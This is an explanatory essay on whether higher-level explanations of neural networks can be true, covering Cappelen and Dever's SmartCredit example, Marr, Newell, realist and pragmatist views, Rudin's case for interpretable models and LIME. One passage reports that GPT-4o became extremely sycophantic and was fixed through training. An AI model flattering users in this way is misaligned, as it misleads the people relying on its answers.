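# Higher-Level Explanations of AI Systems: The Positions Researchers Take

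## What a higher-level explanation is, and where researchers disagree

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an automatic training procedure has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone with access to the program can describe it exactly as a long list of additions and multiplications. In practice, people say instead that it detects faces, does long division, or turned an applicant down because of her debts. These are higher-level explanations, which describe a system in terms coarser than its individual numerical operations, such as concepts, algorithms, reasons or goals. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such explanations can be true of a network, how anyone would find out, and how much it matters if they are not.

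In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) illustrate the problem with an invented bank customer, Lucie, who applies online for a mortgage. She gives the bank her financial history and access to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. A neural network called SmartCredit produced the score, and no human took part. Lucie wants to know what 550 means, what makes it mean that, and which considerations about her, each meaningful in its own right, led to it.

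### What the bank can show her

The bank is willing to show Lucie everything, starting with the network itself. The network is built from "neurons", which are small pieces of arithmetic. The most common kind multiplies each input by a weight (a number that sets how strongly that input counts), adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. Suppose one neuron's inputs are Lucie's income in thousands, 30, with a weight of 2, and her number of late payments, 4, with a weight of −5. The sum is 60 − 20 = 40. If the function turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged, the neuron outputs 40. That 40 is an activation, a number that a network computes internally while it processes an input.

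Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of each layer are the inputs to the next, and the bottom layer outputs the score. SmartCredit has ten layers of 128 neurons, and every neuron is connected to every neuron in the layer below. That makes 16,384 connections between neighbouring layers and about 150,000 across all ten. Lucie's file is a list of about 100,000 whole numbers. If each neuron in the top layer takes the whole list as input, that layer alone performs 12.8 million multiplications. Large language models have billions of weights.

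SmartCredit's programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. The program adjusted its weights a little at a time to bring its outputs closer to the assessors' scores, so nobody chose the weights by hand. The bank explains that the same starting network could have ended up rating people's political affiliation if it had been trained on other data.

Finally, the bank lets Lucie watch the network process her case layer by layer until it outputs 550. This answers none of her questions. The output is just a number, and the bank knows it is a credit score only because it set out to build a credit scorer. None of the multiplications makes the number mean creditworthiness. The training history and the way banks use the score seem more likely to give it that meaning, and some philosophical theories of content, which try to explain what makes a state be about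 something, appeal to such factors. Lucie also wants to know which considerations led to the score. She points to a neuron in the middle of the network whose first output is 13,483 and asks what that number has to do with her. The bank replies that the number has nothing to do with her by itself, since only the network as a whole yields an assessment. She then asks whether the score was due to her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the French film fans she follows on Twitter. The bank can show her where her income sits in the input list, but after that it can only point to the calculations again.

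Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call what Lucie received the straightforward explanation. For a network *f* and an input *x* with output *y*, it is the step-by-step trace of the computation of *f(x)*, which amounts to a formal proof that *f(x) = y*. One exists for every network and every input. It is exact, and researchers can rerun it and intervene at any point, which no biologist can do with a cell.

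They say such a trace is also seldom concise or illuminating. The next applicant's trace contains different numbers, so reading Lucie's does not help anyone predict the outcome. They associate understanding with compression. One equation and a starting position can replace an endless table of a pendulum's recorded positions, and they also cover moments that nobody recorded. But they grant that compression alone is not enough, since zipping a file does not help anyone understand its contents.

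Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* that the full model together with its training data might count as a complete explanation of a decision, but no human could take it in. An explanation that a person can follow has to leave things out, so it is only approximately correct.

### Levels of description

Leaving things out is normal in science. The neuroscientist David Marr gave the example of gas in a bottle, which nobody describes with one equation per particle when temperature and pressure are enough. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that one has to understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

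The top level concerns what the machine computes and why. Marr explains why a cash register adds rather than multiplies by deriving addition from what shoppers rightly expect: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles cost the same whether paid for together or separately, and returning an item cancels its price. The middle level is the algorithm and the way it represents numbers. Most cash registers use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. Binary digits would give the same totals by different steps. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register, and Marr mentions a computer made of wooden toy parts that plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe.

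Marr wanted explanations at all three levels because the levels constrain one another only loosely. He thought studying only neurons to understand perception was like studying only feathers to understand how birds fly.

For a neural network, the bottom level is the arithmetic of the straightforward explanation, and researchers know essentially everything about it. They also know something about the top level, because developers choose the objective that a network trains on. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) shows how far that knowledge can go. Language models learn by predicting the next word in a text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where commonness should not matter. McCoy and colleagues tested this in 2024 on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. When counting the letters in a list, it was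 right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in writing. It deciphered coded messages with 51% accuracy when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The higher-level explanation predicted this pattern, which tracing the arithmetic would hardly have suggested.

Researchers do not know the algorithm in the middle in advance. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) use the recall of facts as an example. Given a subject and a relation, such as France and capital, the network outputs the missing item, Paris. One candidate algorithm raises the scores of all words that go with France, does the same for words that go with capitals, combines the scores and outputs the highest-scoring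 word. A network that stored each pair with its answer would give the same replies. Vilas and colleagues stress that nobody can infer the algorithm from the ability alone.

A network may also not divide neatly into levels. Physicists and biologists can often answer a question at one scale, such as the subatomic or the cellular, without considering the others. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neural networks don't fit this kind of hierarchy, and the features they learn are also hard to interpret.

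We can explain the cash register and the recall of capitals without talk of wanting or knowing. In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1981) proposed a further level of explanation that uses those terms. Engineers already described computers as a stack, with electronic devices at the bottom, then circuits, then logic, then programs. Newell put the knowledge level on top. At this level, the system is an agent with goals, knowledge and a set of possible actions. Its behavior follows a single law, the principle of rationality, under which the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

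People reason like this all the time. If a friend knows where the restaurant is and promised to come, her absence is puzzling, even without a theory of her brain. The law specifies no mechanism, which makes it easy to apply to very different systems. But it is incomplete, because when several actions would serve a goal, or two goals conflict, further principles are needed to determine what the system will do. Newell conceded that nothing guarantees how much of a system's behaviour the knowledge level will cover.

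### Describing what is there, or serving a purpose

Each of these levels offers a vocabulary for explaining a system. At any level, researchers judge an explanation by whether it correctly describes the system or by whether it helps the person who receives it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) puts the contrast in terms of why-questions. On one theory, an explanation is the correct answer to such a question, while on the rival theory it is a good answer for a given speaker to give to a given audience. For example, a research paper on chromosome 21 and Down's syndrome gives a boy a correct answer, but it is probably not a good answer for him.

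The first standard goes with realism, the view that a higher-level explanation can be true or false of the system. The second goes with pragmatism, which judges an explanation by what it lets people predict, change or decide. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), following the philosopher David Danks, distinguishes the two by whether an explanation can include a statement that is not even approximately true. Realists say it cannot, and pragmatists say it can.

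Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who are realists, describe an explanation in which a pen falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. Each step in this story causes the next, but there is no aether, so a realist rejects the story however well it satisfies the person who asked. Realists about networks therefore care about faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, not just whether it sounds plausible.

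Páez (2020), by contrast, argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that explanations of many machine learning models cannot meet the demand for truth. He thinks researchers should relax that demand and ask what understanding an explanation gives the people concerned.

A false explanation can be very useful to somebody. The 2018 paper asks why we should not offer cancer doctors a hypnotising explanation if the only aim is to get more of them to trust an AI's diagnoses. Similarly, suppose Lucie's bank tells her that late payments led it to reject her application, but she pays on time for two years and her score does not move. The explanation was no use to her, though it may have served the bank by ending the correspondence. A pragmatist therefore has to say whose purposes count, and which ones.

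### Three questions that divide researchers

Researchers mainly disagree about whether a higher-level description can be right or wrong about anything beyond the system's arithmetic, whether evidence can single out one such description, and whether the description has to be true or only useful.

Newell gives the realist's best argument that a higher-level description can be right or wrong. Some abstractions fit everything. For example, we can describe any object by its mass and ignore how it looks. The levels of a computer are different, because most conceivable electronic circuits do nothing that behaves like operations on ones and zeros, and so have no description in terms of logic. Whether a particular circuit has one is therefore a fact about the circuit, and an engineer who claims that it does can be mistaken. Newell thought the same of the knowledge level, and called its existence a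 scientific hypothesis that might prove "dead wrong".

Sceptics disagree, and regard such descriptions as loose talk about reliable software. Cappelen and Dever represent this view with a fictional developer called Alfred. GPT-4's miscounting shows that a description of the training objective predicts behaviour, but Alfred can accept that without granting that anything inside the network is a concept, a reason or a goal. Changing his mind would take a higher-level claim about the inside of a network, and that claim would have to pass a test it could have failed.

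Even if there is a correct explanation of a system, the evidence may not reveal it. A cash register prints the same receipts whether it works in decimal or binary, so one would have to open the machine to find out which it uses. Researchers can inspect everything inside a neural network, yet rival explanations remain. Some of these rivals can both be true. It may be true both that a higher income would have got Lucie her loan and that fewer late payments would have. Mattioli and colleagues note that one can always supply arbitrarily many what-if explanations of this kind.

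Having several explanations is a serious problem when they are incompatible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues on circuits, the subsets of a network's parts that researchers credit with a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible circuits even after keeping only those that were faithful and had no superfluous parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that a well-trained network nonetheless has one underlying explanation. They argue that if an account predicts the activations correctly at every layer, it would be a miracle for it to be far from the truth. This is a good reason to believe an account with no competitors, but it doesn't help us choose between two that predict equally well. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often such ties occur in practice.

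*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a pragmatist attitude that treats two theories as equivalent if they yield the same predictions and the same interventions, so a pragmatist need not choose between them. On this view, a circuit that lets researchers reliably change a model's behaviour has value even if nobody can prove that it is the model's "true" computation. The paper also warns that pragmatism can be vague, which lets researchers declare success on an easy test without asking whether the explanation holds elsewhere.

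Realists argue that there is no particular reason to expect a false account that works on the cases at hand to work on new ones. But the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a far more precise explanation than nudging its behaviour does. They add only that the explanation must match what the network does internally, whatever its level of precision.

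### The positions and their methods

Researchers often answer these questions without stating them, by choosing a method. Mattioli and colleagues examined four techniques that mark the parts of an input that mattered to a decision, all of them variations on one calculation. The simplest, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Using it assumes that an explanation exists and that the calculation finds it. A variant called Integrated Gradients explains an input only by comparison with a reference input. It would explain Lucie's score by comparing her with another applicant, and choosing a different applicant could change the explanation.

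Several other methods recur in the debate. Some researchers avoid post hoc explanation, which means explaining a finished model that wasn't built to be understandable, and use decision trees or small linear formulas from the start. Others study a network's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from these activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, each a direction that researchers take to stand for one property. In an interchange intervention, researchers replace part of the activations on one input with the values from another input and observe the effect on the output. Causal abstraction is the formal relation between a network and a simpler model that holds when such changes to the network match changes to the simpler model's variables. LIME fits a simple model to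 the network's behaviour around a single input, without using the network's internals.

The table gives each position in its plain form. Many researchers combine them, and those who explain AI systems by beliefs and goals disagree among themselves.

| Position | Anything right or wrong beyond the arithmetic? | Can evidence single out one description? | True, or only useful? | Favoured methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
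| Higher-level descriptions are loose talk | No; any meaning lies with the people who build and use the system | There is nothing to single out | Useful as shorthand | Measuring error rates and reliability |
| Models should be built to be understandable | Yes, where people can read the model's own workings | Yes for such models; doubtful for post hoc explanations | True; a plausible approximation is not enough | Decision trees, small linear models |
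| Networks contain human concepts | Yes; a concept is at work in the network or it is not | Yes, if activations carry the concept and changing them changes the output as predicted | True | Probes, sparse autoencoders, interventions on features |
| A network implements an algorithm | Yes; the steps match the network's or they do not | Defenders say yes; critics point to rival circuits | True of each step, not only of the output | Circuit analysis, interchange interventions, causal abstraction |
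| Explanations should be judged by their use | Possibly, but little depends on it | Often not, and equally useful rivals can stand side by side | Useful; some falsehood is acceptable | LIME and other approximations, steering a model, testing whether people predict it better |
| AI systems have beliefs, goals and reasons | Yes for realists such as Newell; others use the vocabulary only to predict | Disputed; different goals can lead to the same behaviour | Divided | Behavioural experiments, prediction from goals and knowledge, theories of content |

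## The view that higher-level descriptions are only loose talk

Alfred, the sceptical developer in Cappelen and Dever's book, represents engineers they approached at leading AI companies, who were friendly but regarded the philosophy as lunchtime entertainment. In what Cappelen and Dever admit is a caricature, an engineer cares about a program's error rate, not whether it is "really" a mole detector, and will listen to anyone with mathematics that lowers that rate. Alfred argues with a philosopher in the book, and Cappelen and Dever do not claim to have refuted him.

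### Alfred's argument

Alfred grants that everyone at the bank says SmartCredit's score of 550 means Lucie is a high risk, but he calls this loose talk. He thinks the bank should use the score because the software is highly reliable, whether or not the score means anything.

The philosopher answers with cases in which people act on what programs "say". His doctor removed a mole because a program, SkinVision, said it was probably malignant. By Cappelen and Dever's account, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison partly because another program, COMPAS, said he was likely to reoffend. If the programs said nothing, the surgery and the sentence seem to have had no basis. Alfred replies that it was the doctor and the judge who said these things, though they put them sloppily. He sees nothing odd about having a mole removed because a doctor thinks it is malignant.

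If so, all the meaning comes from the users, and it is a strange coincidence that SkinVision prints "Malignancy chance = 73%" and the doctor means exactly that. Alfred replies that the designers added helpful labels, and that they could instead have made the program draw a graph and taught doctors to read it. But a label can inform a doctor only if the result it describes carries some information, so Alfred then says the meaning comes from the programmer instead. In his view, a beginner whose program prints "Hello World" is greeting the world, and SkinVision is a more complicated way for a programmer to speak.

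The philosopher imagines a perverse programmer who leaves the network unchanged but makes the display print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" where it used to print the 73% message. If outputs mean whatever the programmer makes them mean, SkinVision is now legal software. Alfred finds this absurd, because training made the network a medical detector and changing the display doesn't alter that.

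Printed words complicate the example because they already mean something in English, even when a monkey types them by accident. So the philosopher also describes a stop sign detector that only blinks a red light. If its programmer privately decides that the light signals giraffes, it is hard to believe that this decision makes the device a very bad giraffe detector.

These cases defeat the claim that a programmer's intentions fix what an output means, and Alfred's own protest is the strongest objection to it. When he appeals to training, he accepts that there is a fact about what the network detects that no label can change. But he could deny that this fact amounts to meaning, and say only that SkinVision responds to malignant moles as a smoke alarm responds to smoke. Lucie asked about a neuron halfway through the network, and these cases give no reason to think that such a neuron stands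 for anything, because they concern only the final output.

Alfred then compares his programs to tools. Someone who enters 58 + 67 in a pocket calculator gets 125, and nobody cares what its programmer meant. The philosopher thinks this example works against Alfred, because the calculator's code contains parts that represent numbers and operations. Alfred tries a hammer instead, but people consult SkinVision to find something out, and they don't learn anything from a hammer.

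Alfred replies that he isn't trying to inform anyone. If he builds a pedestrian detector that beeps, he wants the driver to swerve and doesn't care what the driver believes. He thinks doctors differ from nails only in that the easiest way to move them is through their beliefs. He sees programs as "causal prods" that push people to do the right thing. The philosopher objects that a passenger still has to tell a self-driving car where to go. Alfred imagines a later car that checks the passenger's calendar and takes her where she ought to be.

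The philosopher ends by pointing out that we could also treat people as obstacles to steer around, but we would lose something by doing so. If talk of content is no more dispensable for AI than for people, it deserves careful thought. Alfred agrees to hear more, but this concedes less than it seems to. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that we take such talk seriously for people because it makes sense of their complicated behaviour, and that for a calculator an account of the circuits is enough. Experiments are needed to find out whether it makes sense of a neural network's behaviour, and the dialogue does not try to settle that question.

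### Evidence without content

In their last chapter, Cappelen and Dever admit that they wrote the dialogue to favor their own view, and they give Alfred a better position. He would then treat the blinking light as evidence of a stop sign, as he would the signal from any reliable detector, and drop the idea that the light is about anything.

They object that we don't know the network is a stop sign detector. Training guarantees only that it responds to some property, which they call S, that most of the stop sign photographs in the training set have and most of the others lack. S may be too complicated for any person to grasp. A few pieces of coloured tape, or changes to pixels that no person would notice, can make an image classifier fail badly, so the images with S are not always the images of stop signs. Two networks with the same training data can also classify new images differently. They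 conjecture that a theory of reliability that could handle these problems would come close to being a theory of content.

They go too far when they say that success on the training cases gives no reason to trust the system on new ones. An engineer who tests the detector on many fresh photographs of ordinary roads has good reason to expect it to work on ordinary roads, whatever S is. She has no such reason on roads unlike those in the test, or when someone is trying to fool the detector. Alfred can accept that and run more tests. His view is a bigger problem for Lucie. Cappelen and Dever hold that reasons must have content, so if SmartCredit's output has no content about her, there is nothing for the bank to justify. Alfred can only offer her the software's track record.

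### Alchemy and engineering

Some people who build these systems want more than a track record. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award talk at NIPS, the field's main conference, that machine learning had become alchemy. As Cappelen and Dever report, he credited the alchemists with metallurgy, medicines and glassmaking, but added that they also believed in leeches and in turning base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services but not for systems that govern health care.

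Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He pointed out that the telescope came before optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He thought this was because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only once it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because the same attitude had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite evidence that they worked. They had turned instead to methods they could prove theorems about, which he compared to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

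Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, granted that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. He said the trouble was with teaching, because newcomers see entire models working but no small building blocks, so the craft looks like magic. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote with Benjamin Recht, adds that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, controlled like those physicists run. It also corrects one of the talk's examples, a training run that broke after a change in rounding. This was an ordinary software bug, since the change had rounded a setting from 0.999 up to 1 and caused divisions by zero. Other examples held up, including one in which adding numbers in a different order could make training end in a very different place.

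According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed that developers delete the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and run basic sanity tests on its results. When the charge of alchemy came up again some years later, LeCun again defended "bona fide engineering and empirical science", as VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy* reported.

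The exchange supports Alfred less than one might expect. LeCun shares his priorities, but he also says that understanding is good and that researchers should work on it. Researchers eventually developed a theory for every invention on LeCun's list. The two men in the exchange disagreed about how well researchers need to understand their methods before relying on them, not about whether a trained network contains concepts or reasons.

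### The argument from complexity

A sceptic can also accept that networks have meaningful internal states but doubt that anyone will manage to describe them. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports the argument that as systems become more complex, so do faithful explanations of them, until the explanations are useless to us.

Part of this view can be proved. The Kolmogorov complexity of a model is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. If an explanation also gets every output right, a program for the explanation is also a program for the model, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest one. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) uses a proof along these lines to conclude that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong for some input. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) extends the point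 to four conditions that cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Since we can seldom change the environment and want to keep the performance and interpretability, the paper recommends giving up complete faithfulness.

These proofs don't show that explanations are useless, because they treat an explanation as a replacement for the whole model. If the bank tells Lucie that her French film fans made no difference to her score, that one sentence can be exactly true because it doesn't try to reproduce SmartCredit. The theorems also don't establish how much an explanation loses by being slightly unfaithful, a question *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* leaves for future work.

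The shortest program may also be far shorter than the list of weights. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a study in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a network's weights from the other 5%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect short descriptions. A network does well on new data only to the extent that it has picked up regularities in the world, and an explanation can state a regularity briefly, as one equation does for a pendulum. Their argument is weaker for tasks such as recalling capital cities, where there is no rule to state.

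There is little direct evidence on how fast explanations grow with the size of what they explain. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) reports a small experiment with PySR, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of data. The experiment measured how detailed a verbal explanation had to be to capture each formula. The correlation between the size of the formula and the detail needed was 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. The formulas had between 3 and 17 parts, so the result can't be extended to a network with billions of weights.

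Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, responds that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Biologists, he points out, are not discouraged by the harder task. He takes the argument as a call to find better methods.

However, people did not design the part that needs explaining. As *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. We understand the trained network far less well. Potts is right that researchers can observe everything in a network, but the sceptic never denied this, and Lucie understood no more after seeing every number.

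The comparison with biology works better as an argument for modest aims. Biologists cure diseases without a complete and faithful account of the cell, and no theorem rules out partial explanations of networks. To answer the sceptic, though, researchers have to show that such explanations are useful. Potts lists cases in which studying a network's insides led to better models, going back to an image classifier in 2013, but in August 2025 he acknowledged that he had no success story on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the sycophancy.

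### Whose categories are they?

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that researchers have to divide a network into objects to make it readable, and that these divisions may come from the researchers rather than from the network. This difficulty would remain even if someone found a short description.

Their example is Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3.5. Anthropic's researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model and drew graphs of how its features influence one another. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But the method often splits or merges features in ways that make no sense to a person, so the researchers grouped them by hand into "supernodes" with names such as "capital" and "Texas". They reported interpretable graphs for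 only about 35% of prompts, and the graphs left out part of the computation, which they called dark matter.

Pafla and colleagues repeat the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's warning that an investigator can impose categories on a system and then mistake them for a discovery. They add that neural networks succeeded because programmers no longer had to write down categories, and that interpretability researchers are now trying to put the categories back.

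The warning is fair, but it does not show that the Texas group is an invention. The researchers also altered parts of the graph to check that the connections held. If changing a group of features has the effect its name suggests, the group has a role in the network, even though a person chose the name. The name may still overstate that role, and the prompts that yield no readable graph could be the ones where human categories fit worst. Pafla and colleagues do not share Alfred's view. They want explanations that people can use and check while they work, and they doubt that looking inside a network will provide them.

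### Testing behaviour and finding laws of training

Someone who agrees with Alfred can still measure error rates, look for inputs that break the system, and try changes until the errors fall. Potts disagrees with Alfred but would do much the same in the short run. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would pay large teams of people and AIs to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rise and adversaries try harder.

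Researchers who want more than test scores can study training instead of the trained network. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* recommended this in 2019 because the training code is short and we understand it. However, the 2020 review of convolutional networks notes that a network's architecture, objective and learning rule can be described compactly, but that the description also needs the large training dataset, which is not compact.

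Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think laws of training are nonetheless emerging, and propose calling the field "learning mechanics". They agree that the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden. They look for laws about averages, as physicists do with a gas. The best known are the scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the error on new data falls as a power of the computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Each tenfold increase therefore cuts the error by about the same proportion. Nobody can yet reliably predict that proportion from the data.

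Another law concerns the learning rate η, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. If the error is pictured as a landscape, training moves the weights downhill. In a valley with curvature λ, a step takes the weights from a distance *x* from the bottom to a distance (1 − ηλ)*x*. If λ is greater than 2/η (20 for a learning rate of 0.1), each step carries the weights across the valley to a point farther from the bottom. In experiments on three kinds of network, the curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there, although one would expect training either to stay well below the limit or to blow up. Theorists have since worked out that this happens because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter ground.

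Some of this work already saves money. Developers usually have to find a good learning rate by trial and error, and the best value changes as networks get wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the settings so the best value stays almost constant. Developers can now tune a small, cheap network and use the result on a large one.

None of these laws would help Lucie. A scaling law predicts how often a system like SmartCredit will be wrong on average, but it doesn't explain why the system gave her 550. Simon and colleagues accept this limit and say their theory is too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They compare it to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and circuits inside trained networks, to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. They expect to need all three.

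Simon and colleagues want the physics (a theory of training) and the biology (interpretability) to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature is a direction in a network's activations, or that a circuit sits in a small part of the network. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. In return, interpretability gives theorists definite things to explain. For instance, after researchers found induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, theorists built models of how training produces them. Simon and colleagues still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science", nine years after Rahimi's talk. But they hope to do for networks what the theory of evolution did for biology, by explaining how the mechanisms inside networks came about. That goal makes sense only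 if there are mechanisms to explain, and Alfred would not grant that there are.

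## The view that models should be built to be understandable

Some researchers share Alfred's distrust of stories about what goes on inside a network, but they do not think a good track record is enough either. They want to replace the network with a model that people can understand. They mainly criticize post hoc explanations, which are added after a model is built.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes post hoc explanation from transparency, which means that people understand how a model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can go through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. Researchers also call a model transparent when each of its parts has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Sometimes they mean only that they understand the training procedure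 and can prove that it will converge on a single solution. A post hoc explanation can be useful even if the model isn't transparent in any of these senses. A doctor might learn something from a program that shows her similar past cases, even if she doesn't know how it reached its diagnosis. Lipton points out that people's explanations of their own decisions are post hoc too, since nobody can inspect the algorithm in a brain.

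In "The Mythos of Model Interpretability," Zachary Lipton argued that simple models are not always clearer. A weighted sum of thousands of inputs can be harder to understand than a small neural network, and its weights can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system. But he also warned that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce ones that are plausible but false, much as admissions officers have used words like "leadership" to cover up discrimination.

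### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) took this caution further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing against post hoc explanation wherever a decision can do serious harm. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if a company keeps it secret.

Her first premise is that an explanation of a black box is a second model, built to imitate the first. If it imitated the original perfectly, people could use the explanation instead. So the two must sometimes disagree. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person reading it cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases. Like the theorems about complexity, this argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model.

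The second model can also match the original model's output but compute it differently. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race because the linear model did. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS does not seem to be linear. A linear imitation could therefore use race even if COMPAS does not.

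Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. In one of Rudin's examples, a map of the parts of a photograph that influenced a classifier looks almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map shows which parts the classifier used, but not how it used them.

Black boxes also cause trouble for the people who use them. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and a judge who cannot see how it works may not know to allow for that. Its score depends on more than 130 items, which people enter by hand. If they get 1% of the items wrong, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

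Rudin argues that black boxes are not much more accurate than interpretable models, at least for tables of meaningful items such as age and number of arrests. An algorithm called CORELS used records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can read these rules and object to being judged by his age and sex.

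CORELS does not get such a short list by simplifying a larger model. It looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, a rule is kept only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS uses theorems to eliminate large groups of them at once and finds the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

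Rudin reports the same result for credit scoring. In 2018 the company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it, but readable models predicted defaults just as well. One that she co-wrote, which added up separate contributions from the items in a person's file, won a prize. If SmartCredit is no more accurate than a model of this kind, the bank could have used one and told Lucie exactly how much her late payments counted against her.

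Rudin gives a reason to expect more cases in which a readable model is as accurate as an opaque one. A limited amount of data usually leaves many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. She calls this collection the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a readable model. She does not claim to have shown that the set is always large. Her reasoning also implies that more data shrinks the set by ruling out candidates. The success of readable models on criminal records and loan files is therefore weak evidence that they could match a model trained on a trillion words.

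The evidence supports her proposals better than it supports a general ban on black boxes. She suggests that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require companies to report the accuracy of readable models.

### How LIME and saliency maps work

LIME is close to Rudin's picture of a second model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and illustrated its value with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of messages it had not seen in training.

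To explain one verdict, LIME lists the words in the message, whatever form of input the classifier itself uses. It makes many copies with randomly chosen words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a simple formula *g*, which gives a weight to a limited number of words and adds up the weights of those still present. The formula has to minimise

Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²,

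where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's output for the copy *z*, and π(*z*) is larger for copies closer to the original. If deleting a word usually lowers the probability of atheism by 0.3, that word gets a weight of about 0.3.

The words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had relied on a quirk of the data, which was not apparent from its accuracy. So even a rough imitation of a model can expose a fault. Rudin makes a similar concession about a network for reading x-rays that had relied on the word "portable" printed on the images. She thinks even a post hoc explanation would have revealed this.

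Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a weighted sum cannot be faithful where the classifier's behaviour is very irregular even close to the message. They also noted that LIME, which explains images by blanking out patches, would never reveal that a classifier identifies "retro" photographs by their sepia tint. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also identifies the random sampling of copies as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

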